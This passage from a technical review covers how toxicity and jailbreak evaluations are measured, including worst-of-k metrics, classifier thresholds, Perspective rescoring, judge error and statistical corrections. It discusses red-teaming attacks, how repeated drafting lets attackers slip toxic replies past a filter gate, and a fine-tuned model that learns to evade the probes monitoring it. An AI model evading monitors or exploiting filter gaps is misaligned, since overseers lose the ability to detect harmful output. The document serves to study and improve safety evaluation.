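EMT = (1/N) × Σ max(s_i1, …, s_ik), summed over the prompts i = 1 to N.

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations reaches the threshold. The main measure in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark usually called HELM, is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier labels toxic. Some papers report the mean score.

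Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. Their toxicity scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second.

| Metric | Value at threshold 0.5 | Value at threshold 0.4 | Grows with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Toxicity probability | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| Toxic fraction | 17% | 33% | No |
| Mean score | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |

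Expected maximum toxicity and the mean score don't apply a threshold to the continuations. But most papers report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and sorting the prompts requires a threshold, so the choice of threshold affects even these two metrics.

Worst-of-25 metrics can make a model look much more toxic than metrics based on a single continuation. In the 2020 results, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, and the other four models ranged from 44% to 60%. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had the same small version of GPT-2 write only one continuation per prompt. About 4.2% of its continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. The gap between 48% and 4.2% comes mainly from the number of attempts per prompt, so it isn't evidence that the model improved.

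If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk and the continuations were independent, 66% of prompts would produce at least one flagged continuation in 25. The published figure is lower, probably because flagged continuations cluster on the prompts that are much more likely to elicit abuse. The two teams also used Perspective years apart, and its scores changed in between.

*Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, notes that both worst-of-k metrics rise with k. Comparisons therefore need the same k throughout, but the original paper, by Gehman and colleagues, used different values when it tested ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. They drew 25 continuations per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, because each took 14 seconds. PPLM's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 17%, compared with 23% for the next best method, further training on harmless text.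 If the 17% comes from 10 continuations, the figure for 25 could be as high as 37%, so PPLM may not have been the better method.

HELM draws five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, so its worst-of-k figures aren't comparable with those from the original procedure. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that HELM used Perspective's score for the first passage Perspective picked out in a text, while Gehman and colleagues used the score for the whole text. They also found that HELM counted identical toxic continuations once but still divided by five. Some models' settings made them likely to write the same continuation every time, and five identical toxic continuations would give a toxic fraction of 20% instead of 100%.

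### What the worst of 25 does to classifier errors

Toxicity probability counts a prompt against the model if the classifier flags even one continuation, so a single false alarm is enough. If a model never writes anything toxic and the classifier's errors are independent, the share of prompts counted as toxic is

1 − (1 − FPR)^k.

| FPR | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
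| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |

With an FPR of 1%, which would be excellent for a gate, the classifier counts a harmless model as toxic on 22% of prompts. The error also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model writes something toxic in 1% of its continuations, and the classifier catches 80% of those. The true toxicity probabilities are 0% for the harmless model and 22% for the second, but the measured ones are 22% and 36%. The measurements rank the models correctly but make the second look only 1.6 times as toxic as the harmless one.

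Real errors are correlated, since continuations of the same prompt tend to share a subject. If all the false alarms fall on a tenth of the prompts, where the FPR is 10%, the average FPR is still 1%, but the share of prompts counted as toxic drops from 22% to 9%. If the classifier wrongly flags all 25 continuations of each affected prompt, the share is 1%. The 22% is therefore close to the worst case for a classifier with that average FPR.

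*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of how low Perspective's false positive rate (FPR) can be. The most heavily filtered models in the paper had a toxicity probability of about 1% on non-toxic prompts, so Perspective can't have flagged much more than 1% of those continuations, and it probably flagged far fewer. But the text had already passed another toxicity classifier, which would have removed many of the harmless continuations that classifiers mistake for toxic ones. Perspective's FPR could be considerably higher on text from an unfiltered model.

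Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the continuations. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the filtering made the models less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, the raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when toxic text is rare, so the metric is least reliable for the least toxic models, which developers most want to compare.

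The 20-token limit can cut a word short, so that "assistant" becomes "ass", and Welbl and colleagues warn that such fragments can trigger a classifier. Twenty tokens may also be too few to judge the text. Perspective agreed with human raters more closely on longer continuations.

Expected maximum toxicity doesn't apply a threshold to the continuations, but it has the same weakness. Suppose a model's continuations are all harmless and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The mean is 0.2, but the expected maximum is 0.33 for five continuations and 0.38 for 25. A model can therefore score 0.38 without writing anything a reader would object to.

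Scores can also bunch together at the top of the scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic texts nearly identical scores close to 1, including 0.9956 for a line of fictional dialogue full of swearing. Once one continuation reaches that ceiling, a far worse one can hardly raise the maximum. If a classifier gave every text either 0.01 or 0.99, expected maximum toxicity would almost equal toxicity probability. Papers that report both, such as *UniDetox* (2025), which calculates them mainly with Detoxify, may therefore provide less independent evidence than two separate metrics would.

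*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, reports that even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to produce at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective classified as toxic. The toxic fraction, or the share of all those continuations classified as toxic, would have helped readers judge how often a user would see one. It still includes false positives but doesn't magnify them, so a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would give a harmless model a toxic fraction of 1%.

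### When a different threshold changes the ranking

A paper's main claim is often that one model is less toxic than another, and this can hold even if every figure depends on the threshold. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Detoxify. Its program works through a model's most probable replies, rather than sampling them, and calculates bounds on the chance of a toxic one. A reply counts as toxic if Detoxify's score crosses the threshold at any point as the text grows. A prompt counts as risky if the program can show that the chance of a toxic reply exceeds a set limit (10% in the main experiments).

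The threshold test used 318 extremely toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with an added instruction that pushed the models towards abuse. The table gives the number of risky prompts.

| Model | Threshold 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

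The largest change was 42 prompts, or 13%, for Llama-3.1-8B. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that no model changes risk band. A reader deciding which of the four models to avoid would reach nearly the same answer at any of these thresholds. Gemma and Qwen2.5 swap ranks at a threshold of 0.8, but they are never more than six prompts apart, so the test gives little reason to prefer either.

This test was likely to show little effect from changing the threshold, however, because the prompts were extreme and Detoxify scores many toxic texts so close to 1 that few fall between 0.4 and 0.8. Ordinary prompts and a classifier with more scores in the middle of the range would probably produce larger changes. Llama's count is less certain than the others because the program used up its computing budget on every Llama prompt and may have left some risky ones unproven.

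Changing the threshold can greatly change each model's measured rate while barely changing how the models rank. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tested 11 models for risky behaviour rather than toxicity, at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The rankings at any two thresholds had a Spearman correlation above 0.95, with only minor swaps in the middle. But as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5, GLM-5's rate fell from 48.2% to 2.9%, while GLM-4.7's fell from 89.6% to 51.3%. GLM-4.7 therefore looks about twice as risky as GLM-5 at the lowest threshold and about 18 times as risky at the highest. A claim that one model is "ten times safer" than another may hold only at some thresholds.

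*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found the same pattern when the instructions to a judge model changed instead of a threshold. This 2026 paper ranked six models under 12 versions of the instructions. On average, switching from one version to another reversed the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and the reversals were mostly among the four in the middle.

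Changing the metric does produce a clear reversal in *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 21,559 pornographic, violent or bloody images to captioning models and had Perspective score ten captions per image. They reported toxicity probability at a threshold of 0.5 and a metric of their own, which subtracts the share of outputs above a threshold from the share of inputs above it and averages the difference over many thresholds. A higher value on their metric means a less toxic model.

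| Captioning model | Toxicity probability | Threshold-averaged metric |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | 3.41% | 90.16 |
| VinVL | 2.06% | 89.56 |
| CLIP-ViL | 0.74% | 88.99 |

OFA is the most toxic of the three models by toxicity probability but the least toxic by the new metric, which averages over thresholds. The share of captions above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, equals the mean score. Since every model received the same images, the new metric ranks the models by their mean score. CLIP-ViL's mean is about 0.012 higher than OFA's. At most 0.74% of CLIP-ViL's captions score above 0.5, and those add at most 0.0074 to its mean, so more than a third of the gap must come from captions below 0.5.

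Differences among such low scores are weak evidence of differences in toxicity. A caption that scores 0.12 is not meaningfully ruder than one that scores 0.10, but across 200,000 captions the difference can decide the ranking. The mean score avoids an arbitrary threshold but lets small quirks in the scores of harmless text affect the result. In this case, the toxic fraction at two or three thresholds would be more informative than either published metric. The choice of metric mattered less in the detoxification experiments by Goyal and colleagues, who prefer averages, because their steering methods did best on both the average score and the share of outputs above 0.5.

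*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) also runs seven classifiers at thresholds where each flags the same share of online comments as the reference labels do. The same approach works for comparing language models, but a team has to pool all the models' texts and set one threshold per classifier. If it set a separate threshold for each model's texts, every model would have the same toxic fraction.

### The same texts, scored again

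A classifier's owner can change a model's measured toxicity by retraining the classifier, even if the threshold stays the same. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of Jigsaw's retraining by running old texts through Perspective again.

"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" describes a February 2023 rescoring of the prompts and continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, a figure Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The full sentences had been divided equally among the four quarters of the scale, but after rescoring 49% were in the lowest quarter and 5% in the highest.

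Many of the changes corrected mistakes. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11 with the newer version, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words that the older version had missed, such as one buried in a long username. The newer version was probably the better classifier on these texts, so the 2020 results had partly measured the older version's errors, but this improvement does not make the old and new figures easier to compare.

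In April 2023, the team then rescored all the model-written texts that HELM had released. HELM had added 37 models over about six months, and each model kept the scores it received when it was added. The new scores changed the toxic fraction of 13 models and the rank of 24. For expected maximum toxicity, 18 values and 21 ranks changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved most, from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction, where 1st is the least toxic.

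text-curie-001 moved those 12 places when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The models in that part of the table were so close that text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its value stayed at 0.101. With 5,000 continuations per model, a toxic fraction of 0.10 has a standard error of at least 0.004 from chance alone, so many neighbouring ranks meant little even before the rescoring. The least toxic models hardly moved. A more worrying problem than the number of swaps is that the newer version usually gave lower scores, so a model added early looked worse than an equally toxic one added later.

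Research on detoxification has the same problem, because many papers copy the results of earlier methods instead of rescoring their texts. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original texts from UDDIA, a detoxification method accepted at a conference a couple of months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large drop.

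The UDDIA paper compared its method with others using scores taken from a 2021 paper, and those scores also changed. After putting all the results on a common scale, Pozzobon and colleagues found that UDDIA looked more toxic relative to most of the other methods than its paper had reported. This would be expected if a newer, more lenient version of Perspective had scored UDDIA and an older, stricter one had scored the other methods. Another method, DAPT, looked less toxic relative to the rest.

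Pozzobon and colleagues recommend scoring all the texts in a comparison with the same version of Perspective and publishing the texts with the date of scoring. *Goodtriever*, a detoxification paper from later that year, rescored every earlier method's continuations with a single version. For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed control set with each addition. If the control set's scores change, all the earlier models' texts need rescoring too.

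### Old labels on the prompts

Rescoring only the continuations creates a subtler error. Researchers who use RealToxicityPrompts usually keep the published labels for the prompts, so their prompts are scored with a 2020 version of the classifier and their continuations with a later one. Pozzobon and colleagues compared the published results for the models in the original paper with results from rescoring the continuations alone and from rescoring both continuations and prompts. Rescoring the continuations lowered the measured toxicity, and rescoring the prompts as well raised it again, most of all for toxic prompts.

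The last two cases use the same prompts, continuations and scores. The difference comes from moving about 10,300 prompts, such as the one about arthropods, out of the toxic group. Suppose a model's toxicity probability is 80% on prompts that both versions label toxic, 30% on those that only the old version labels toxic, and 10% on the rest.

| Toxicity probability | Old prompt labels | New prompt labels |
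|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 56% | 80% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 10% | 12% |

Both averages rise, even though the model and its overall toxicity are unchanged. The prompts that move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group are milder than the rest of the first group but worse than the rest of the second, so moving them raises both averages. Nearly half of the prompts with the old toxic label weren't toxic by the standard applied to the model's answers, so a reader relying on the old labels would wrongly conclude that the model resists toxic prompts fairly well.

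Old labels distort comparisons between models less. If every model continues the same prompts and one version of the classifier scores all the continuations, the models face the same test, however the prompts are labeled. But it is a mistake to read the result as a measure of how a model responds to toxic prompts, or to compare it with results from a paper that sorted the prompts differently.

### After Perspective

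After Perspective closes, a team can't place a new model in HELM's old toxicity ranking or compare it with the 2020 results for GPT-2. Anyone who holds unreleased continuations from an earlier paper can score them all with the same version only until then.

The 5.9 million scores that Hartmann and colleagues released will replace some of this. They collected the scores between May and August 2026, and the release includes 198,231 rows from RealToxicityPrompts, about two per sentence. Researchers can use them to:

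- sort the dataset's prompts by a late version of Perspective instead of the 2020 one;
- see how far the scores have moved since 2020;
- run an open classifier on the same snippets and choose the threshold at which it flags as many as Perspective did.

A threshold matched in this way may not suit a new model's output, which can differ a good deal from the sentences people wrote on web pages in the 2010s.

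The release does not include HELM's continuations, and researchers can't use it to find out what the 2020 or 2023 version would have returned. Each score has a request date but no version number. The files contain identifiers instead of texts, so researchers first have to find the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Hartmann and colleagues want the scores used only as a fixed historical reference. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights.

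Published continuations will therefore matter more than published scores. HELM released its models' outputs partly so that others could test whether its conclusions depended on the toxicity detector. Anyone can run Detoxify or a newer open classifier over those texts and over a new model's continuations of the same prompts, then rank all the models together. The new scores won't match the original tables, but they will be comparable with each other. If the team records the exact model file and threshold, others can reproduce the scores years later, which was never possible with Perspective. Models can't be rescored this way if a paper published only their expected maximum toxicity and not their continuations.

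## How these choices change the results of attacks and defences

A paper about a defence compares a model's output with and without the defence, so the main result depends on the evaluator. Error is more likely than when a team measures a single model, because many defences contain a classifier, and the team may use the same classifier to measure the result.

*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) describes such a defence for DialoGPT, a small chatbot. The defence runs Toxic-BERT, the oldest Detoxify model, on each draft reply. If Toxic-BERT flags the draft, the defence hides the words in the user's message that led to the toxic part, and the chatbot writes a new reply, repeating this until Toxic-BERT passes one. In 100 conversations with an automated attacker, the defence removed all the toxic replies, according to Toxic-BERT.

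The defence's score was close to the lowest possible because it never releases a reply that Toxic-BERT flags. Mehrabi and colleagues also checked their results with two held-out classifiers, Perspective and Xu and colleagues' dialogue safety classifier. The gap is clearest in a second experiment, in which GPT-2 continued 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without one round of the defence.

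| Evaluator | Part of the defence? | Fall in toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT | Yes | 81% |
| Perspective | No | 31% |
| Dialogue safety classifier | No | 23% |

All three figures fell, so the defence did more than exploit Toxic-BERT's errors. But the Toxic-BERT figure alone would make the defence look more than twice as effective as either held-out classifier's figure does.

Thresholds may explain part of the gap. Mehrabi and colleagues used the developers' default thresholds, including 0.5 for Perspective, and reported no results at other settings. They found that Toxic-BERT was the least sensitive of the three classifiers, the safety classifier was the most sensitive, and Perspective was the closest to human judgement. The defence changes only the outputs that Toxic-BERT flags. Suppose the safety classifier flags 1,000 outputs and Toxic-BERT flags 300 of those. The other 700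 stay as they are, so the number flagged by the safety classifier can't fall by more than 30%, even if every rewritten output is harmless. A lower threshold for Toxic-BERT might have narrowed the gap, but the defence would then also have rewritten more outputs that were already harmless.

The choice of classifier also changed which attack looked strongest. Two of the team's own attacks ranked highest under Perspective and Toxic-BERT, while an older attack ranked highest under the safety classifier. Human raters found the attacks about equally effective, with toxic replies in roughly 20% of conversations. With 100 conversations per attack, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance, so each classifier's ranking was weak evidence of which attack was strongest.

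### What a gate lets through

A gate's own verdicts can't show how much toxic text it releases, but its error rates can. If a share π of drafts is toxic, the gate misses π(1 − TPR) of all drafts and correctly passes (1 − π)(1 − FPR). The toxic share of what it releases is therefore

residual toxicity = π(1 − TPR) / (π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)).

If 5% of generated replies are toxic, and the gate blocks 80% of those and 5% of the non-toxic ones, then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9025), or 1.1%, of the released replies are toxic. Scoring the released replies with the same gate would give a toxicity rate of zero, because the gate has already blocked every reply it classifies as toxic.

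A held-out evaluator avoids that mistake, but its false alarms introduce another. Suppose it has the same true positive and false positive rates as the gate, and its errors are independent of the gate's.

| Measured by | Toxic before the gate | Toxic after the gate | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate itself | 8.75% | 0% | 100% |
| Held-out evaluator | 8.75% | 5.8% | 33% |
| Perfect labels | 5% | 1.1% | 78% |

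The held-out evaluator understates the improvement because most of its flags, before and after gating, are false alarms on harmless replies, which the gate is not meant to remove. Perspective's 31% in the GPT-2 experiment may therefore be too low, and Toxic-BERT's 81% is probably too high. If the evaluator shares some of the gate's errors, the improvement it measures moves towards 100%.

The formula also shows that whether the gate replaces a flagged draft with a stock sentence or has the model try again makes little difference in ordinary traffic but a large difference under attack. Suppose an attacker's prompt makes 90% of drafts toxic. A gate that substitutes a stock sentence releases a toxic reply 18% of the time. If the model instead keeps drafting from the same prompt until a reply passes, 65% of the released replies are toxic, because each new draft is another chance for the classifier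 to miss. Mehrabi and colleagues' defence reduces this risk by changing the prompt before each new attempt.

### What people found after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues used separate classifiers for filtering and evaluation when they filtered a model's output, but not when they filtered its training text. They trained their own BERT classifier to filter output, so that Perspective could remain a held-out evaluator. They sampled up to four drafts and released the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They used Perspective to filter training text because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation.

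Both defences worked well, as measured by Perspective. The undefended model produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 87% of toxic prompts. The strictest training filter lowered this to 41%, the output filter to 31%, and the two together to 8%.

The team then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. They deliberately included many high-scoring continuations, which would otherwise have been too rare to study, and weighted the results to compensate. After the strongest defences, raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. When the model with the strictest training filter was given prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 30.2% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might mainly have removed harmless mentions of gay people.

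The defences had drawbacks that the toxicity score didn't measure. The strictest training filter discarded 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for text about the women. It also worsened predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the dialect associated with white Americans.

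Perspective scores also suggested a difference between the dialects that human ratings did not confirm. When the team used tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of the others. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, which shows no clear difference. The two measures aren't identical, since the Perspective figure uses the worst of 25 continuations, but a paper that relied on Perspective alone would have reported a disparity that may not exist.

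Average prediction loss can also fail to reveal harm caused by a filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of drafts can raise the average loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. With ε = 1% and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, about a quarter of the increase that the strictest training filter caused on the least toxic documents. A filter could therefore block every text about female actors and barely change the average loss.

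### Two equally safe systems with different attack success rates

Papers about attacks usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks after which a judge labels the model's output harmful. Most of these judges look for compliance with a dangerous request, which is a much broader target than toxicity, but their errors affect the result in the same way. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

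E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures an attack success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. The judge's true positive rate is therefore 90% on the first system and 76% on the second, and its false positive rates are 30% and 16%. The measured success rates differ despite equal accuracy because the judge's mistakes on the first system are mostly harmless outputs labelled harmful, while those on the second are mostly harmful outputs labelled harmless.

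The choice of judge can reverse which model looks safer. In one reported case, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Success can also be counted in incompatible ways across papers. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack had an ASR of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new attack's result was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the older one's on a single response. As with worst-of-25 toxicity metrics, extra attempts alone raise the figure. On a different set of requests, the team tried 50 responses to each request with no attack at all. The judge marked at least one response as a success for 83% of requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 attacks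 on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the error formula for α gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests, and it works equally well for a toxicity evaluator. Suppose a defence cuts a chatbot's true toxicity rate from 20% to 10%, and the evaluator has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%.

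| | Without the defence | With the defence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True toxicity | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Measured toxicity | 0.8 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Corrected toxicity | (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 20% | (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10% | 50% |

Before the defence, the evaluator measures the overall rate correctly because its misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is 20%. Below that level, false alarms outnumber misses, so the measured rate is too high. A team that checked only the overall rate on the undefended model would not notice this problem and would understate the defence's effect.

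The correction depends on estimates of TPR and FPR, which come from texts that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry that uncertainty through. If r is the measured rate on n outputs, and people have labelled n₀ harmless and n₁ toxic texts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

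With 100 harmless and 100 toxic labelled texts and a very large n, the corrected 10% in the table has a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR, because most outputs are harmless. Labelling 165 harmless texts and 35 toxic ones would narrow the interval slightly, to 4.4 points either side. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many of each to label.

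The correction fails if TPR and FPR are equal, because the evaluator then flags toxic and harmless texts equally often and the denominator is zero. If they are close, the result is unstable: with a difference of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. The formula can also return a negative rate when the measured rate is below the estimated FPR.

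In the extreme case, a gate scores the replies it has already released. It flags none of them, toxic or harmless, so its TPR and FPR on those replies are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that missed about four fifths of the problems in conversations with transaction software. It similarly argues that a reported problem rate near zero from such a judge puts no useful limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the conversations.

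Correcting the measured rate with error rates from a different system can cause a mistake that is harder to notice. Suppose the defence in the table removes crude insults but leaves veiled ones, and the evaluator's TPR drops from 80% to 50%. The measured rate is then 9.5%. Correcting it with the old TPR gives 6%, so the defence seems to have cut toxicity by 70% when it actually cut it by 50%. If the TPR stays at 80% but the FPR doubles to 10%, correcting with the old FPR gives 16%, and the defence seems to have cut toxicity by only 20%.

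Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where such borrowing reversed a comparison between two models. Language models judged whether the two models' answers to exam questions were correct. In biology, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's for one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 for the other. Using one shared set of human labels to compare the models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. In mathematics, where the judges were better and more consistent across the two models, the corrections worked relatively well.

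Fiedler's simulations favour another estimator, prediction-powered inference. It takes the toxicity rate that people found in a labelled sample and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on all outputs and its rate on that sample. It is more stable when the judge is poor, but it needs labels for every system. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the test set contain different shares of toxic texts, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. That condition is doubtful for a defence, because the defence changes what the model writes. With either estimator, it is therefore safer to label separate random samples of the defended and undefended outputs.

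### Judges compared with people and with each other

Judges can differ greatly on the same text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a dedicated classifier and three general chat models with human majority votes on 596 outputs from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 97.4%. The chat models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their TPR was only 6% to 65%.

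The measured ASR equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's TPR/precision. If half of a model's outputs were harmful, the measured ASR would be 58% with the classifier and at most 4% with the least sensitive chat model. A paper that used the chat model as its judge could therefore present such a model as almost safe.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common evaluators and notes that they define success differently. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) show that a stricter definition doesn't lower every system's ASR equally, so it can affect rankings. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored 5,269,564 outputs with two widely used judges, HarmBench's classifier and the stricter StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower ASRs, but the gap varied widely, reaching 25% for some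 attacks and 24% for some models. By any single definition of success, at least one judge was often wrong, but the team had no human labels for these outputs to determine which.

Beyer and colleagues did have human results for a smaller comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human raters judged 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's safe, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The automated judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a published chart, but the error in reading a chart is far smaller than the difference between the automated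 and human results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform much worse. It compared the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 outputs from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate for one model and 58% for another.

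Moving the threshold would not have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful output above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, and guessing would achieve 50%. Combining the judges did not help much either, and on several requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

People labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so these figures don't describe judges on ordinary output. The selection removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. A judge that is correct on all of 900 refusals and on 57% of 100 difficult outputs has an overall accuracy of 95.7%. The selection probably explains much of the contrast with *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which checked four judges against human labels and found that HarmBench's judge agreed with them best, both with and without defences. The difficult outputs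 still matter a great deal to an ASR, which counts only the flagged outputs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also multiplied each attack's ASR by StrongREJECT's precision on that attack. In one test, this adjustment moved the attack that had ranked as most effective to last place. That attack generated the most responses per request, up to 10,000, which gave StrongREJECT the most chances to raise a false alarm.

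The new ranking is only a partial correction. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back misses. The full correction is

true rate = measured rate × precision / TPR,

and nobody could estimate StrongREJECT's TPR without labelling some of the outputs it had passed. If it missed more successes for some attacks than for others, the order could change again. The paper is also inconsistent about the labels themselves. It gives 1,437 outputs as harmful, which is 22% of the total, but prints the share as 78%. The finding that precision varies between attacks is more secure than any particular corrected ASR.

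### What a sound report includes

Many papers still don't use a held-out classifier, so readers can't tell whether their conclusions would hold under a second one. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), for example, measures toxicity only with Detoxify, at a threshold of 0.5. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), the relative results stayed the same when an open classifier replaced Perspective. A second classifier may also weaken a conclusion, as in *DSCD* (2025), where the defence scored lower when GPT-4o replaced a RoBERTa classifier as evaluator.

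If a defence trains the model against a classifier, a team can also test the model with classifiers that weren't used in the training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a model with probes of its internal activity, then tests it with the original probes, two held-out probes, and two new probes trained on the model's activity after fine-tuning. If the original probes no longer detect toxicity but the new ones do, the model has learned to evade the original probes, and its internal signs of toxicity remain.

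Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for every new attack or defence, which is enough to reveal a serious failure but not to estimate a small error. If people find that 20 of 100 flagged outputs are harmless, the true share could be from about 12% to 28%. The sample should include outputs the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that the team can estimate how many harmful outputs the judge missed. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) advises reporting classifier scores, judge models' choices and human preferences separately, since they are not interchangeable.

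The team should report the evaluator's results at several thresholds to show whether the defence still helps and whether the ranking holds. They should also vary the gate's own threshold and report how many harmless replies it blocks at each setting. A defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, which is why Beyer and colleagues want every paper on defences to report wrongful refusals alongside safety. Mehrabi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with a defence that changes the subject. It removed 100% of toxic replies by Toxic-BERT's count, but raters found its replies poorly related to the conversation.

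Chouldechova and colleagues call for judge error to be reported by model and by attack, because an overall accuracy can hide differences that distort a comparison. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes close to this standard. People labelled 600 outputs from four recent models, and the team re-examined every disagreement with the automated evaluator without showing the earlier verdicts. The human labels and the evaluator agreed on 89.0% of the outputs. The false positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3.0% for the other three models, so false alarms had little effect on the comparison between models.

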